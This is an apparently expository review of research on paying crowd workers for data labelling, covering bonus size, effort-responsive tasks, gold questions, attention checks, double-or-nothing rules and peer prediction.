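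Workers who doubt that a bonus will be paid value it less, as if the bonus were smaller. Suppose extra care raises the chance of qualifying for a ten-cent bonus by 20 percentage points. That care is worth two cents to a worker who trusts the requester to pay, but only one cent to a worker who thinks there is a 50% chance of being paid. Workers may also doubt that their work will be marked fairly, since they usually can't see the answers the requester checks it against.

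Delay weakens a bonus even if payment is certain. In *What Motivates Effort?*, people whose pay would arrive two or four weeks later worked less hard than people paid the same rate immediately. Paying a ten-cent bonus promptly and reliably may therefore do more than raising it to twelve cents. Distrust also makes experiments harder to interpret, because the same offer may have less effect coming from an unknown academic account than from a requester with a long record of paying.

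### Where the results conflict

| Experiment | Base pay and bonus | Group without a bonus? | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and colleagues | 30 cents; about 3 cents | Yes | Questions about a website | Little effect, except from two schemes involving other workers' answers |
| Harris | 6 cents a rating; 3 or 6 cents | Yes | Rating résumés | Closer match with the expert, more time spent |
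| Yin and colleagues, 2013 | 1 cent a task; 4 to 32 cents | No | Clicking buttons, spotting differences | No effect of size, but an effect of changing it |
| Yin and colleagues, 2014 | 3 cents an item; 2 cents on some items | Yes | Identifying words and colours | Faster work, accuracy sometimes higher and sometimes lower |
| Yin and Chen | 5 cents a puzzle; 5 cents | Yes | Word searches | Bonuses on every puzzle not worth their cost |
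| Laux and colleagues | £4.50; £3 | Yes | Judging wheelchair access | About two points more accurate |

The clearest conflict is between Harris's experiment and the one by Shaw and colleagues. Both included a group without a bonus and asked for judgments that take some thought, but the bonus could earn a worker about three cents in Shaw and colleagues' experiment and up to $2.88 in Harris's. The 2013 experiment by Yin and colleagues conflicts with Harris's less than it seems to, because Harris compared a bonus with no bonus, while Yin and colleagues compared large bonuses with even larger ones.

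All three results would make sense if quality rises with the size of the bonus and then levels off, or if bonuses, whatever their size, help with résumés but not with websites or button-clicking. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to test several bonus sizes, including no bonus, on one task and then offer similar bonuses on different tasks, as Ho and colleagues did in 2015.

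## When extra effort improves a label and when it does not

Ho and colleagues offered American workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar for good work on four tasks, and the offer clearly improved the work on only two. They concluded in 2015 that a bonus is likely to raise quality only when a task is effort-responsive, meaning that trying harder produces better work. Their experiments also suggest that workers on a flat rate already act as if quality affected their pay, because the requester might reject careless work.

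### Proofreading for an extra dollar

In the first experiment, 1,000 workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had planted 20 common spelling mistakes. Everyone saw the same preview and accepted the job at 50 cents. The researchers then randomly assigned the workers to three groups. One group heard nothing more about pay, one was promised an extra dollar unconditionally, and one was promised the dollar only for finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found.

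Workers with the conditional offer and workers promised the dollar whatever they found both found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than those on the flat rate. Both gains were only just statistically significant by the usual test. Only about half the workers with the conditional offer earned the bonus, so the requester paid them an average of $0.97 each, against $1.50 with the unconditional dollar. Each additional mistake found therefore cost about 36 cents instead of 77.

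### Rejection as a hidden incentive

Surprisingly, the unconditional dollar helped even though finding more mistakes did not increase it. Another part of the same experiment may explain why. Ho and colleagues told half the workers in each pay group that they would certainly be paid if they found at least one mistake, and the first mistake came before the third line. This guarantee cut the number of mistakes found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus, slightly more than the bonus had added, and by 1.3 among those promised the extra dollar. It made no reliable difference to workers who had to find 75% of the mistakes.

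Ho and colleagues infer that workers on Mechanical Turk saw all pay as partly dependent on performance. Workers who fear rejection have a reason to keep reading, and a stronger one when $1.50 is at stake than when 50 cents is. Guaranteeing payment removed that reason. But workers who earned the bonus for meeting the 75% standard were already safe from rejection, because Mechanical Turk allowed bonuses only on accepted work.

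The guarantee may also have changed what workers thought the requester wanted. A person told that finding one mistake is enough might aim lower even if they weren't worried about rejection, and Ho and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible. An experimenter could separate this effect from fear of rejection by guaranteeing payment without naming a number of mistakes. If fear of rejection was the cause, a higher flat rate might improve quality less on platforms where requesters can't easily refuse to pay.

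### How high a standard, and how large a bonus

Ho and colleagues then gave 585 new workers the same proofreading task and varied the standard for earning the one-dollar bonus. Workers who had to find 25% of the mistakes others found caught 1.1 more mistakes than workers with no bonus, and those who had to find 75% caught 1.2 more, but only the second gain was significant at the 5% level. A standard of 100% produced no reliable gain, perhaps because some workers thought it was hopeless and gave up.

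Another group could earn the dollar by finding five mistakes. The article contained 20, so 25% of the mistakes that others found could never be more than five, and the two targets were nearly the same. Yet workers told to find five found 1.9 fewer than workers told to find 25%, and about 0.8 fewer than workers offered no bonus. They had not stopped reading any earlier. Workers didn't know how many mistakes the article contained, so those in the 25% group may have thought they needed more than five. The five-mistake offer may also have acted like the guarantee, since workers who had found five could be confident that the requester would accept their work.

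A five-cent bonus for reaching the 75% standard had little or no effect, and raising the bonus from 50 cents to a dollar added only a little to the gain. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results and estimated that an extra dollar of bonus led workers to find 1.4 more mistakes.

### Does it matter that the money is a surprise?

The proofreaders learned about the extra money only after accepting the job, so they may have worked harder out of gratitude. Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra had found a similar effect on oDesk, a marketplace for longer jobs. People who accepted work at $3 an hour and then received an unexpected raise to $4 did better work than people offered $4 from the start.

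To test this explanation, Ho and colleagues used a second task. Workers looked at 20 pairs of pictures, half identical and half with small differences, and said which pairs matched. The researchers first paid people five cents to join a mailing list, then randomly invited 200 of them to each of four versions of the job. One version paid 50 cents and another paid $1.50. A third advertised 50 cents and revealed an unconditional extra dollar after workers had accepted. The fourth advertised 50 cents plus a dollar for judging at least 80% of the pairs correctly. Similar numbers of workers finished each version, so the higher advertised rates don't seem to have much changed who took part.

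Both unconditional raises improved accuracy, and whether the raise was a surprise made no detectable difference. So gratitude doesn't seem to explain the gains, at least in these jobs, which took about nine minutes, while those in the oDesk experiment took three hours. Workers who had to earn the dollar did better than all the others, including those who got the same dollar unconditionally. On this task, unlike in proofreading, tying the money to accuracy improved the work as well as saving money.

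### Two tasks on which bonuses did little or nothing

Ho and colleagues next asked 220 workers to transcribe two images of handwriting, again for 50 cents. Some could earn a $1 bonus by getting 90% of the words right in one of the images, but they didn't know which one. The bonus had no significant effect on accuracy overall. On the harder image, accuracy was 93.5% with the bonus and 92.3% without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

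Workers without the bonus already got 95.2% of the words right across both images, so they had little room to improve. Most would also have met the 90% standard without trying any harder.

For the fourth task, the researchers chose recordings of people with heavy accents, to leave more room for improvement. They asked 400 workers to transcribe ten clips of about five seconds each. Workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right. Others could earn a dollar for transcribing 80%, 85% or 90% of the words correctly in five of the clips, but none of these offers reliably improved accuracy. Workers with the 85% target did better than those without a bonus on 52 of the 97 different words in the recordings and worse on 44, about what one would expect from chance.

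Unlike scores on the handwriting task, scores on this task had plenty of room to rise, so Ho and colleagues suggest that the workers had reached the limit of their ability. Offering a dollar won't help someone make out a word they can't understand through an accent. The requester would probably do better to find clearer recordings or workers who know the accent.

### What laboratory experiments had already found

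The idea that incentives help only on tasks where extra effort improves the result came from earlier laboratory research. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared people who earned nothing, a little or a lot for doing well. The most common result was no change in average performance. Money helped most consistently in dull clerical work, and often in tasks such as remembering a list.

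In one example, people took a memory test on accountants' checks of a company's records. Those who could earn money for correct answers worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee. The extra effort helped a good deal with recall, where they remembered 12.0 items compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group. It hardly helped when they only had to recognise the items on a new list, where they scored 16.3 compared with 15.8.

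Other studies measured effort by how far people's pupils widened rather than by how long they spent on the task. In a 1969 experiment, people learned pairs such as "3" and "frogs". When a correct answer was worth five cents instead of one, their pupils widened slightly more and the share of words they remembered rose from 18% to 55%. In a 1968 experiment on mental arithmetic, higher pay also widened people's pupils but did not improve their accuracy, which was already 88% at the lower rate.

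Extra effort can make answers worse. Students in one study had to predict which of their peers had won honours, and received a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Those paid for correct predictions abandoned the formula more often and did slightly worse than unpaid students. A labelling bonus could have the same effect if it leads workers to override a sound rule in the instructions.

Camerer and Hogarth describe their review, which Ho and colleagues call a meta-analysis, as informal. They chose many of the studies because they already knew of them, and mostly counted results instead of combining them statistically. They found that higher pay often reduced the spread of results even when the average stayed the same, probably by discouraging careless answers. A bonus might therefore remove some of the worst labels without changing average accuracy. They also guess that one session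 of practice improves performance about as much as doubling or tripling the incentive. When ability limits performance, paying for practice may be a better investment than raising the incentive.

### Testing a task before offering a bonus

Ho and colleagues propose a simple way to predict whether a bonus will help. The requester runs a small pilot at a flat rate and plots each worker's time against the quality of their work. If workers who spend longer do noticeably better, extra effort probably improves quality on that task, and a bonus may be worth trying.

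The test correctly identified which of the study's own four tasks responded to a bonus. Among workers without a bonus, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found in the proofreading task and 0.17 more correct answers in the picture task. Time had no significant relationship with quality in the handwriting and speech tasks. But with only four tasks, someone picking two at random would have a one in six chance of choosing the two that responded.

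Time is also a poor measure of effort. A worker may take longer because they read slowly or answered the phone with the task open. Laux and colleagues found that workers with both detailed rules and a bonus took 32% longer to label photographs than workers with neither, but they may have spent some of the extra time applying the rules.

Even if effort were measured perfectly, its correlation with quality across workers would not show that effort improves quality, because workers also differ in skill. Suppose a skilled proofreader finds 15 mistakes in five minutes and a weaker one finds 10 in eight minutes, and three more minutes would help each of them find two more. Extra effort helps both, yet the plot shows the slower worker doing worse. If good spellers happen to work slowly, the plot could instead show slower workers doing better even when extra effort doesn't help.

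In 2019, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi a set of reasoning problems (*Cognitive Biases*). Some students could earn $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, more than a typical month's income for them. The larger reward increased the time students spent by about 40% but reliably improved accuracy on only one of six kinds of problem.

Some students had to work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, given the rate of the disease and the test's error rates. On the abstract version of this and a similar problem, the larger reward led students to spend over two minutes longer, but their accuracy didn't improve. They were apparently trying but didn't know how to solve them. The larger reward improved accuracy only on a set of trick questions with tempting wrong answers, from about 38% to 48%. Yet among students offered the same reward,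 those who spent longer did barely better on any of the problems. A requester relying on the pilot test would probably have expected no gain from the larger reward, and been wrong about the trick questions.

The requester could avoid these difficulties by offering the bonus to a randomly chosen half of the workers in the pilot. This would measure the effect the requester cares about, but the pilot would need many workers to detect a gain as small as the ones Ho and colleagues found.

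### Later evidence from Mechanical Turk

Apparently no one has published a direct replication of Ho and colleagues' experiments. The closest later evidence is DellaVigna and Pope's *Stability of Experimental Results* (2019), which tested the same pay schemes on different tasks. They ran their experiments in 2018 with about 9,800 Mechanical Turk workers and published the results in a journal in 2022.

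Workers who pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes pressed faster when they earned more for each point. Others spent ten minutes copying occupations from Second World War conscription cards, and paying them up to five cents a card had no clear effect on how many they completed. A third group had to copy 40 cards and could then do up to 20 more. They did 8.6 extra cards on average without extra pay, and 17.4 when paid five cents for each.

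The card-copying work was the same in both versions. Workers with a ten-minute limit could respond to the money only by working faster, and they may already have been close to their top speed. Workers who could choose when to stop could easily do more by working longer. So whether a task is effort-responsive can depend on what workers can change and what the requester counts, as well as on the work itself.

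DellaVigna and Pope paid for quantity, so their results are only indirect evidence about label quality. They did check whether the pay schemes affected accuracy on the timed cards and found no systematic relationship between accuracy and the number of cards completed.

### A model of what workers expect

Ho and colleagues explain their results with a version of the principal-agent model, an economic model of someone who pays for work whose effort they cannot observe. In the standard version, a worker weighs the expected payment against the cost of the effort. A guaranteed payment gives the worker no reason to try harder, however large it is. Ho and colleagues add the worker's own beliefs about how good the work has to be. The value to the worker of producing work of quality q is

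U(q) = p Pr(base|q) + b Pr(bonus|q) − c(q).

Here p is the base pay and b is the bonus. Pr(base|q) and Pr(bonus|q) are the worker's estimates of the chance that work of quality q will earn each payment. The last term, c(q), is the burden on the worker of producing that quality, and it can be negative if the worker enjoys doing the job well. The worker chooses the quality with the highest value.

Suppose a job pays 50 cents if the work is accepted, plus a possible one-dollar bonus. A worker would need 20 cents to make up for the effort of doing it carelessly and 60 cents for doing it carefully. The worker expects careless work to have a 70% chance of acceptance and a 20% chance of earning the bonus, and careful work to be certain of acceptance and have an 80% chance of the bonus. Careless work is then worth 0.7 × $0.50 + 0.2 × $1 − $0.20 = $0.35 to the worker, and careful work is worth $0.50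 + 0.8 × $1 − $0.60 = $0.70, so the worker takes care.

| Offer | Value of careless work | Value of careful work | Worker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 base, no bonus | $0.15 | −$0.10 | Careless |
| $0.50 base, $0.05 bonus | $0.16 | −$0.06 | Careless |
| $0.50 base, $1 bonus | $0.35 | $0.70 | Careful |
| $1.50 base, no bonus | $0.85 | $0.90 | Careful |
| $1.50 base guaranteed, no bonus | $1.30 | $0.90 | Careless |
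| $0.50 base guaranteed, $1 bonus | $0.50 | $0.70 | Careful |

The invented numbers reproduce the main pattern in the proofreading experiments. A bonus improves the work if it is large but not if it is tiny. Higher base pay improves the work only while the worker thinks careless work might be rejected. Guaranteeing the base pay makes no difference when the worker is already aiming for a large bonus.

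Taking care increases a worker's chance of earning the base pay (p) by 30 percentage points and the bonus (b) by 60, but costs the worker another 40 cents. It is therefore worthwhile when 0.3p + 0.6b is more than $0.40. With a 50-cent base, the bonus has to exceed about 42 cents. If the worker thinks there is only a 50% chance that the requester will honour the bonus offer, it has to exceed about 83 cents. Huang and colleagues heard this worry from workers.

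The formula leaves out the damage a rejection does to a worker's approval rating, but this is easy to add. If this worker expects a rejection to cost 90 cents in future earnings as well as the 50-cent payment, careful work becomes worthwhile without a bonus.

Whether a bonus makes a worker take more care depends on how much care improves the chance of earning it and how much extra effort care takes. If the chance of a bonus is 20% with or without care, as it might be for someone struggling to understand an accent, no bonus is large enough to change the worker's choice. If careful work takes hardly more effort than careless work, as with legible handwriting, the worker will take care anyway.

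A bonus must also be more likely for good work than for bad. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, workers drew boxes around objects in pictures. The boxes scored 59.5 on a 100-point measure of fit when workers received a bonus for their workload after the task, compared with 73.7 under the ordinary payment scheme. One possible reason is that a bonus for workload doesn't reward careful drawing.

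### How far the model resolves the earlier conflicts

In the model, a bonus changes the worker's choice only if it exceeds a certain size. Harris's bonus probably did, and every bonus in the 2013 experiment by Yin and colleagues may have too, but Shaw and colleagues' bonus was probably too small.

Mason and Watts's finding that higher flat pay did not improve accuracy is harder to explain. Ho and colleagues suggest that the instructions in that experiment may have given workers a clear idea of what the requester would accept. If workers believed that ordinary work was sure to pass, a higher rate gave them no reason to do better. The proofreaders in Ho and colleagues' own experiment had no such guidance. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment measured what workers believed about rejection.

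The model also can't explain every result. Raising the base pay by a dollar adds one dollar times Pr(base|q) to the value of the work, and this probability is never lower for better work than for worse. So a raise can't make careless work more attractive than careful work if the worker's beliefs and costs stay the same. The same is true of a larger bonus. Studies in which quality fell at high pay therefore need another explanation, such as workers racing each other for a limited batch. The formula doesn't include past offers either, and these affected the workers in Yin and colleagues' 2013 experiment.

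Workers' beliefs are hidden, so researchers can easily explain almost any remaining result by choosing beliefs that fit it after the fact. A stricter test would be to ask workers, before they start, how likely the requester is to accept careless work and how likely to accept careful work. If Ho and colleagues are right, raising flat pay should improve quality most among workers who think careful work is much more likely to be accepted, and should have no effect on those who expect to be paid either way.

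## Checking work with known answers and setting the bonus rule

A requester can't see how much effort a worker makes, but can count the worker's right answers to gold questions, which are items whose answers the requester already knows. Workers who can't tell which questions are gold have to take care over every item to score well. Pay that depends on the gold score can therefore reward effort on the whole job. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) calls the rule that turns the score into money a "payment function". Under a good payment function, workers earn the most when they try hard enough and answer truthfully.

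### Setting a pass mark

The simplest rule is to pay a bonus to everyone who reaches a pass mark. Laux and colleagues, for example, required eight right answers out of ten. Under this kind of rule, a careful worker can miss the bonus and a careless one can get it. The table shows how often three kinds of worker would pass under different rules, assuming their errors are independent.

| Pass mark | 85% accurate | 70% accurate | Coin-flipper |
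|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 95% | 65% | 17% |
| 8 of 10 | 82% | 38% | 5.5% |
| 9 of 10 | 54% | 15% | 1.1% |
| 15 of 20 | 93% | 42% | 2.1% |
| 16 of 20 | 83% | 24% | 0.6% |

With ten gold questions, raising the pass mark from eight to nine keeps out most of the remaining coin-flippers, but it also cuts the share of workers with 85% accuracy who earn the bonus from 82% to 54%. Adding questions can reduce both errors. A pass mark of 15 out of 20 lets through more good workers and fewer coin-flippers than eight out of ten. People who are careless only some of the time are much harder to catch. A worker with 70% accuracy passes about a quarter of the time when the pass mark is 16 out of 20.

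More gold questions also cost more, because the requester pays for answers that add nothing to the dataset. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* cites a rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price, that the number of gold questions should be about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. That means ten gold questions for 100 labels and 100 for 10,000. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) reports simulations in which requesters used gold scores to decide which workers' labels to buy, and every selection method tested did better with more gold questions.

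Gold answers can be wrong. *SemStyle* (2018), a study of computer-written picture captions, required CrowdFlower workers to get at least 70% of the gold questions right. Workers consistently failed a few of these questions, so the researchers revised or removed them. They then added new gold questions from items on which all three workers had agreed. This is a cheap way to get more gold questions, but if the three workers share a misunderstanding, their wrong answer becomes the gold answer and the requester penalises anyone who answers correctly.

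### Attention checks

An attention check tests whether a worker is reading at all. It is usually an instruction to select a particular answer, so it is easy to write and has an indisputable right answer.

Workers can pass such a check and still produce poor labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. To qualify, they had to pass at least 80% of the attention checks in a test. The researchers excluded one person who got two out of three right, and another who passed the checks but hardly agreed with the others about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively (average kappa 0.13). The remaining six all scored 100% on the checks in the main round, so those scores could not be used to choose between them.

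A check can also look like ordinary work. Participants in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) judged whether a model's answers were correct, and one item contained an obvious error. Someone guessing would pass that check half the time, but the researchers also tied pay strongly to accuracy over the whole session and could reduce pay for very fast responses or for ratings that hardly varied.

### Gold questions for preference data

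Preference comparisons often have no right answer, so for gold questions a requester has to find pairs on which nearly everyone would agree. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend pairs that have a clear winner and resemble the rest of the job. If people split evenly over a pair, the requester can't judge a worker's effort from the answer. If gold pairs look different from the others, workers can spot them and make an effort only on those.

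Liu and colleagues use a reward model to estimate the probability p that people will prefer the first answer in a pair. They measure the model's certainty as 2|p − 1/2|, so a pair at 50% scores 0 and a pair at 99% scores 0.98. The requester takes the most certain pairs as candidates, and human experts then remove the unsuitable ones. Liu and colleagues tested one reward model on six preference datasets. In most of them, it matched the recorded preference on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs.

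The human review matters because a reward model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. If it has learned to favour long answers, its confidence may be highest for pairs in which one answer is much longer, and a requester who used those pairs as gold would be paying workers to favour long answers too. Choosing the highest-confidence pairs also makes the gold less representative of the rest of the job, especially if most of the job is close calls.

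Liu and colleagues compared such gold questions with attention checks in an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and chose the safer one in each. For 45 people, two of the nine pairs were gold questions chosen by the reward-model method. The other 45 saw the same two pairs, each with an added sentence that labeled it an attention check and gave the answer to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting those two pairs right. The other seven pairs also had a fairly clear safer answer, so the researchers could use them to measure accuracy.

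| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold questions separated accurate workers from inaccurate ones somewhat better than the instructed checks did. But each person's accuracy came from only seven pairs, so a single mistake changed it by 14 points. With either type of check, the gap in accuracy between workers who passed and workers who failed was less than one mistake per person, and the difference between the two gaps was even smaller. The instructed checks may also have confused some careful people, because the researchers chose the required response at random. When it was the less safe response, the added sentence contradicted the main instruction.

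The experiment tested how well the checks detected careless work. It didn't test whether a bonus made people more accurate, because both groups had the same bonus offer. Liu and colleagues suggest that gold questions may encourage more careful behaviour, but a larger gap between people who passed and those who failed doesn't show this, since people who were already careful would also be more likely to pass.

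### Checking workers against themselves

Requesters can check a worker's consistency without knowing the right answer by showing the same pair twice. They were already using repeated items on Mechanical Turk. In *QAScore* (2022), workers rated computer-generated questions about a passage. Each HIT contained 11 ordinary questions and nine for quality control, which included repeats and deliberately bad questions. Workers who passed the checks usually spent longer on the task than those who failed, but the checks took up nearly half of each HIT.

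Liu and colleagues worked out when repetition beats expert review in *How Humans Help LLMs*, an earlier paper by much of the same team. As in the model of the worker at the start, t is the share of items a worker attends to. An inattentive worker gives the same answer twice half the time. An attentive one does so with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for genuine wavering. The chance that two answers match is then

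1/2 + t(1 − δ)/2.

Agreement with an expert follows the same pattern, with c in place of 1 − δ. For a pair on which a share p of people and a share q of experts prefer the first answer, c is 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2), and the requester averages this over all the pairs checked. A check is more informative about attention when the number multiplying t is larger, so repetition is more informative than expert agreement when 1 − δ is greater than c.

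Suppose attentive workers repeat their answers 95% of the time, so 1 − δ is 0.9. The value of c is only 0.04 on pairs that split both workers and experts 60/40, and 0.64 on pairs that split them 90/10. Expert review becomes more informative than repetition only when at least about 97% of both groups prefer the same answer. The number of checks needed for a given precision grows roughly with the inverse square of the multiplier, so expert review would need about twice as many checks as repetition on the 90/10 pairs and hundreds of times as many on the 60/40 pairs.

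This advantage depends on δ being small, which Liu and colleagues consider natural for attentive workers but did not measure. The requester also needs to know δ. A worker whose answers match 86% of the time may be attending to 80% of items with δ at 0.1, or to 90% with δ at 0.2. A bonus for consistency would pay the same in both cases, although in the second the worker tries harder but wavers more.

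Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, or form one on the spot from the context. In two preference datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's judgment of whether the prompt was harmful. A requester who pays or keeps only consistent workers may therefore change which views the dataset contains, as well as removing careless answers.

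### What ideal pay would look like

Once a requester has a measure of quality, the next decision is how pay should depend on it. Liu and colleagues analyse this with a principal-agent model in which the worker chooses t and gets a payoff of

G(w) − E(t).

Here w is the pay, G(w) is what that money is worth to the worker, and E(t) is the burden of paying attention. The requester's payoff is

μ(t) − w,

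where μ(t) is the value of labels produced with that much attention. More attention makes the labels more valuable, but each further improvement is worth no more to the requester than the last and is at least as tiring for the worker.

If requesters could see how attentive a worker was, they would choose the level of attention that gave them the highest payoff and pay just enough for the worker to accept the job. Economists call this minimum the participation constraint: the worker must do at least as well by accepting the job as by turning it down. But the requester sees only the results of n checks and has to base pay on those. This adds an incentive constraint, which is that the level of attention the requester wants must also give the worker the highest expected payoff. Liu and colleagues study how much the requester loses compared with the case where attention is visible.

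The gap arises because check results depend partly on luck and workers in the model are risk-averse. Suppose a payment of w dollars is worth √w to the worker. A guaranteed $16 is worth 4. An even chance of $9 or $25 is also worth 4, since √9 is 3 and √25 is 5, but it costs the requester $17 on average. The extra dollar compensates the worker for the risk. With more checks, the results depend less on luck, so the requester pays less to compensate for risk.

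### Why a pass-or-fail bonus wastes information

If pay rises in a straight line with measured quality (a linear contract), the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks. With a bonus for reaching a pass mark, it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If these rates held exactly, going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the gap to 25% of its former size under linear pay, but to about 42% under the bonus.

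Suppose, for example, that a worker can earn $10 for getting at least 80 of 100 gold questions right. At 90% accuracy, the worker will almost certainly pass. Easing off to 87% raises the chance of failing from 0.1% to 1.7%, which costs about 16 cents in expected bonus. If the worker values the saved effort at 50 cents, easing off is worthwhile. But slipping from 83% to 80% would raise the chance of failing from 17% to 44%, at a cost of about $2.66. The worker will therefore settle a little above the pass mark.

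With more gold questions, workers can safely lower their effort and settle closer to the accuracy required for the bonus. Because they adjust their effort this way, a good worker's chance of failing by bad luck shrinks slowly as the requester adds questions, whereas it would shrink exponentially if effort stayed fixed. The requester therefore has to keep compensating workers for that risk.

Paying ten cents for each right answer would remove this incentive, since three more points of accuracy would be worth 30 cents at any level of accuracy. The pay is also an average over many checks, so luck on any one of them has little effect. Liu and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make the gap shrink faster than 1/n, although another rule might produce a smaller gap that shrinks at the same rate.

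Both results assume that workers can adjust their effort continuously. Frick, Iijima and Ishii had earlier found that if workers choose from a few effort levels, the gap under a pass-or-fail bonus shrinks exponentially. A worker who can only be careful or careless cannot ease off slightly. Continuous effort seems more realistic for someone labelling thousands of pairs, but some decisions are closer to all-or-nothing, such as whether to paste every pair into a chatbot.

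The assumption about risk matters just as much, because if workers cared only about their average pay, linear pay could reach the ideal with a single check, provided the requester could set base pay freely. Workers also need to understand the rule well enough to respond to it. Liu and colleagues illustrated the results with simulations that used assumed values for the worker's effort and attitude to money, and didn't test the payment rules on people.

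A pass mark still gives the requester more control than linear pay over how much effort workers choose to make, as Liu and colleagues note in their paper on gold questions. A worker told to get 80 out of 100 answers right knows what the requester expects, whereas one offered ten cents per correct answer may decide that 65 is enough.

### Double or nothing

Someone who doesn't know an answer will guess if a right answer pays and a wrong one doesn't reduce their pay. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a payment rule that makes it worthwhile to skip such questions. In the paper's example, a job contains three gold questions and the reward starts at ten cents. The reward doubles for each gold question the worker gets right, so three right answers earn 80 cents. It stays the same for each one skipped, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

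A worker who answers when 70% sure has a 70% chance of doubling the reward and a 30% chance of losing it. Answering multiplies the expected reward by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so answering is better than skipping. At 40% confidence, answering multiplies it by 0.8, so skipping is better. The requester can set any confidence threshold T by multiplying the reward by 1/T for each right answer. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a right answer raises the reward by a third.

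Shah and Zhou prove that losing everything for one mistake follows from a much milder requirement, that workers get the minimum payment, here zero, if every gold question they attempt is wrong. The rule must also leave a worker exactly at the confidence threshold indifferent between answering and skipping, or it would encourage the wrong choice just above or below the threshold.

Under the mild requirement, a worker who gets one gold question wrong and skips the others is paid zero. If the worker instead answers one of the skipped questions with confidence exactly at the threshold, the expected pay must still be zero. Pay can't be negative, so it must be zero even if that second answer is right. The same argument applies to each remaining question, so one mistake always reduces the pay to zero. The double-or-nothing rule, with its multiplier set by T, is the only one that meets both requirements.

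An additive rule can also encourage workers to skip when unsure. With three gold questions, it could pay a third of the 80 cents for each right answer, half as much for each skipped one, and nothing for a mistake. But on yes-or-no questions, a worker who guessed at random would average 40 cents, and one who skipped everything would also earn 40. Under double or nothing, either would average ten cents with three gold questions and less than a tenth of a cent with ten. The payment for skipping everything can't be zero, because then a worker who knew none of the answers would have nothing to lose by guessing.

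*Believing without Seeing* (2025) describes an additive bonus rule. People answering ten questions with the help of a model's explanations received $2, plus ten cents for each right answer and minus ten cents for each wrong one. Answering "unsure" didn't change the bonus. This rule rewards answering whenever a person is more than 50% confident. But the bonus couldn't fall below zero, so a person with no bonus could guess without risking any money.

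### What happened when workers could skip

Shah and Zhou tried their rule on Mechanical Turk in nine experiments that ranged from labelling images to transcribing speech. In each experiment, 35 workers received a fixed amount per correct answer and could not skip questions. Another 35 could skip under the double-or-nothing rule. A third group of 35 worked under an extended version of the rule, in which they could skip and also said how confident they were. Both new schemes produced a much lower error rate on the questions workers attempted, at a similar or lower total cost in most cases.

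Skipping leaves the requester with fewer labels, so the researchers also compared majority votes in the five multiple-choice experiments. Majority votes from workers who could skip were usually more accurate, and in many comparisons they had half the errors or fewer. However, these workers were also paid under a different rule from the baseline group, so a plain "I'm not sure" button might have produced some of the same gain without putting anyone's bonus at risk. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and doubt that people could fully understand the rule after a few short tasks.

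The rule also exposes workers to the kind of risk that is costly in Liu and colleagues' model. A worker who answers ten gold questions, each with 95% confidence, has only a 60% chance of earning any of the variable pay. Shah and Zhou argue that this matters little when people do dozens or hundreds of small jobs a day, because good and bad luck soon average out. This is reasonable for jobs that pay 80 cents, but the argument is weaker for a monthly bonus from a vendor.

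Double or nothing needs questions with one right answer. In preference labelling, workers may be unsure because the two responses are about equally good, and the reward model should learn this. If workers skip those pairs to protect their bonus, the dataset will make people's preferences look more clear-cut than they are.

### When workers recognise the gold

Any rule that pays workers for their scores on gold questions depends on them not knowing which questions are gold. If the set is small, the questions have to be reused, and workers may remember them. According to *SemStyle*, CrowdFlower never gave the same worker a gold question twice, so a worker who had seen them all couldn't continue the job. But different workers can still share information, and *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) showed that those who do can identify likely gold questions, even when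 the requester randomises them or generates them automatically.

In the experiment reported in the journal version, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, workers spent more time on items flagged as likely gold without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. A larger bonus, though, would give workers more reason to rush through items they knew didn't count.

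Using more gold questions makes them harder to recognise, and Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred. In preference data, a gold pair with an obvious winner may also stand out among close calls, even to someone who has never seen it. Their Prolific experiment could not show how serious this problem is, because its ordinary pairs also had fairly clear winners.

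## Paying for agreement when the right answer is unknown

A requester can use gold questions only if some of the answers are already known. When nobody knows the answers, or the question is a matter of taste, the requester can still compare workers' answers and pay more to those whose answers match. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score answers this way. In theory, the better rules make careful, honest work the most profitable choice, but people in experiments have not always responded as predicted.

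### Why plain agreement fails

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays two workers whenever they give the same answer. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in 2004 in an online game in which two strangers saw the same picture and scored if their labels matched. Lehmann's 2025 review of more than 25 payment rules, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx. The player does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", since the partner probably doesn't know the species.

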